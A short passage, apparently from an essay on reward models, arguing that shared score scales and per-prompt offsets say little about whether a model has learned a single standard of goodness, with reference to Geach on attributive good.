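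Scoring every response on one scale is therefore no evidence that a reward model has learned one standard. A developer could train unrelated models for proofs and condolences, then use a router to present them as a single scorer. A proof and a condolence that both scored 2.1 wouldn't necessarily be equally good. Arbitrary offsets aren't evidence against a single standard either, because a utilitarian judge could rank the replies to every prompt by how much good they would do without comparing a condolence with a proof.

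Preference data constrains how a change to a reply affects its score, because the prompt's offset cancels when both replies answer the same prompt. Evidence for one standard has to come from whether the same changes have similar effects on other prompts. Ratings that fix the offsets may not help much, because an annotator who gives both a condolence and a proof 4 out of 4 may mean only that one is a good condolence and the other a good proof, as Geach would expect.
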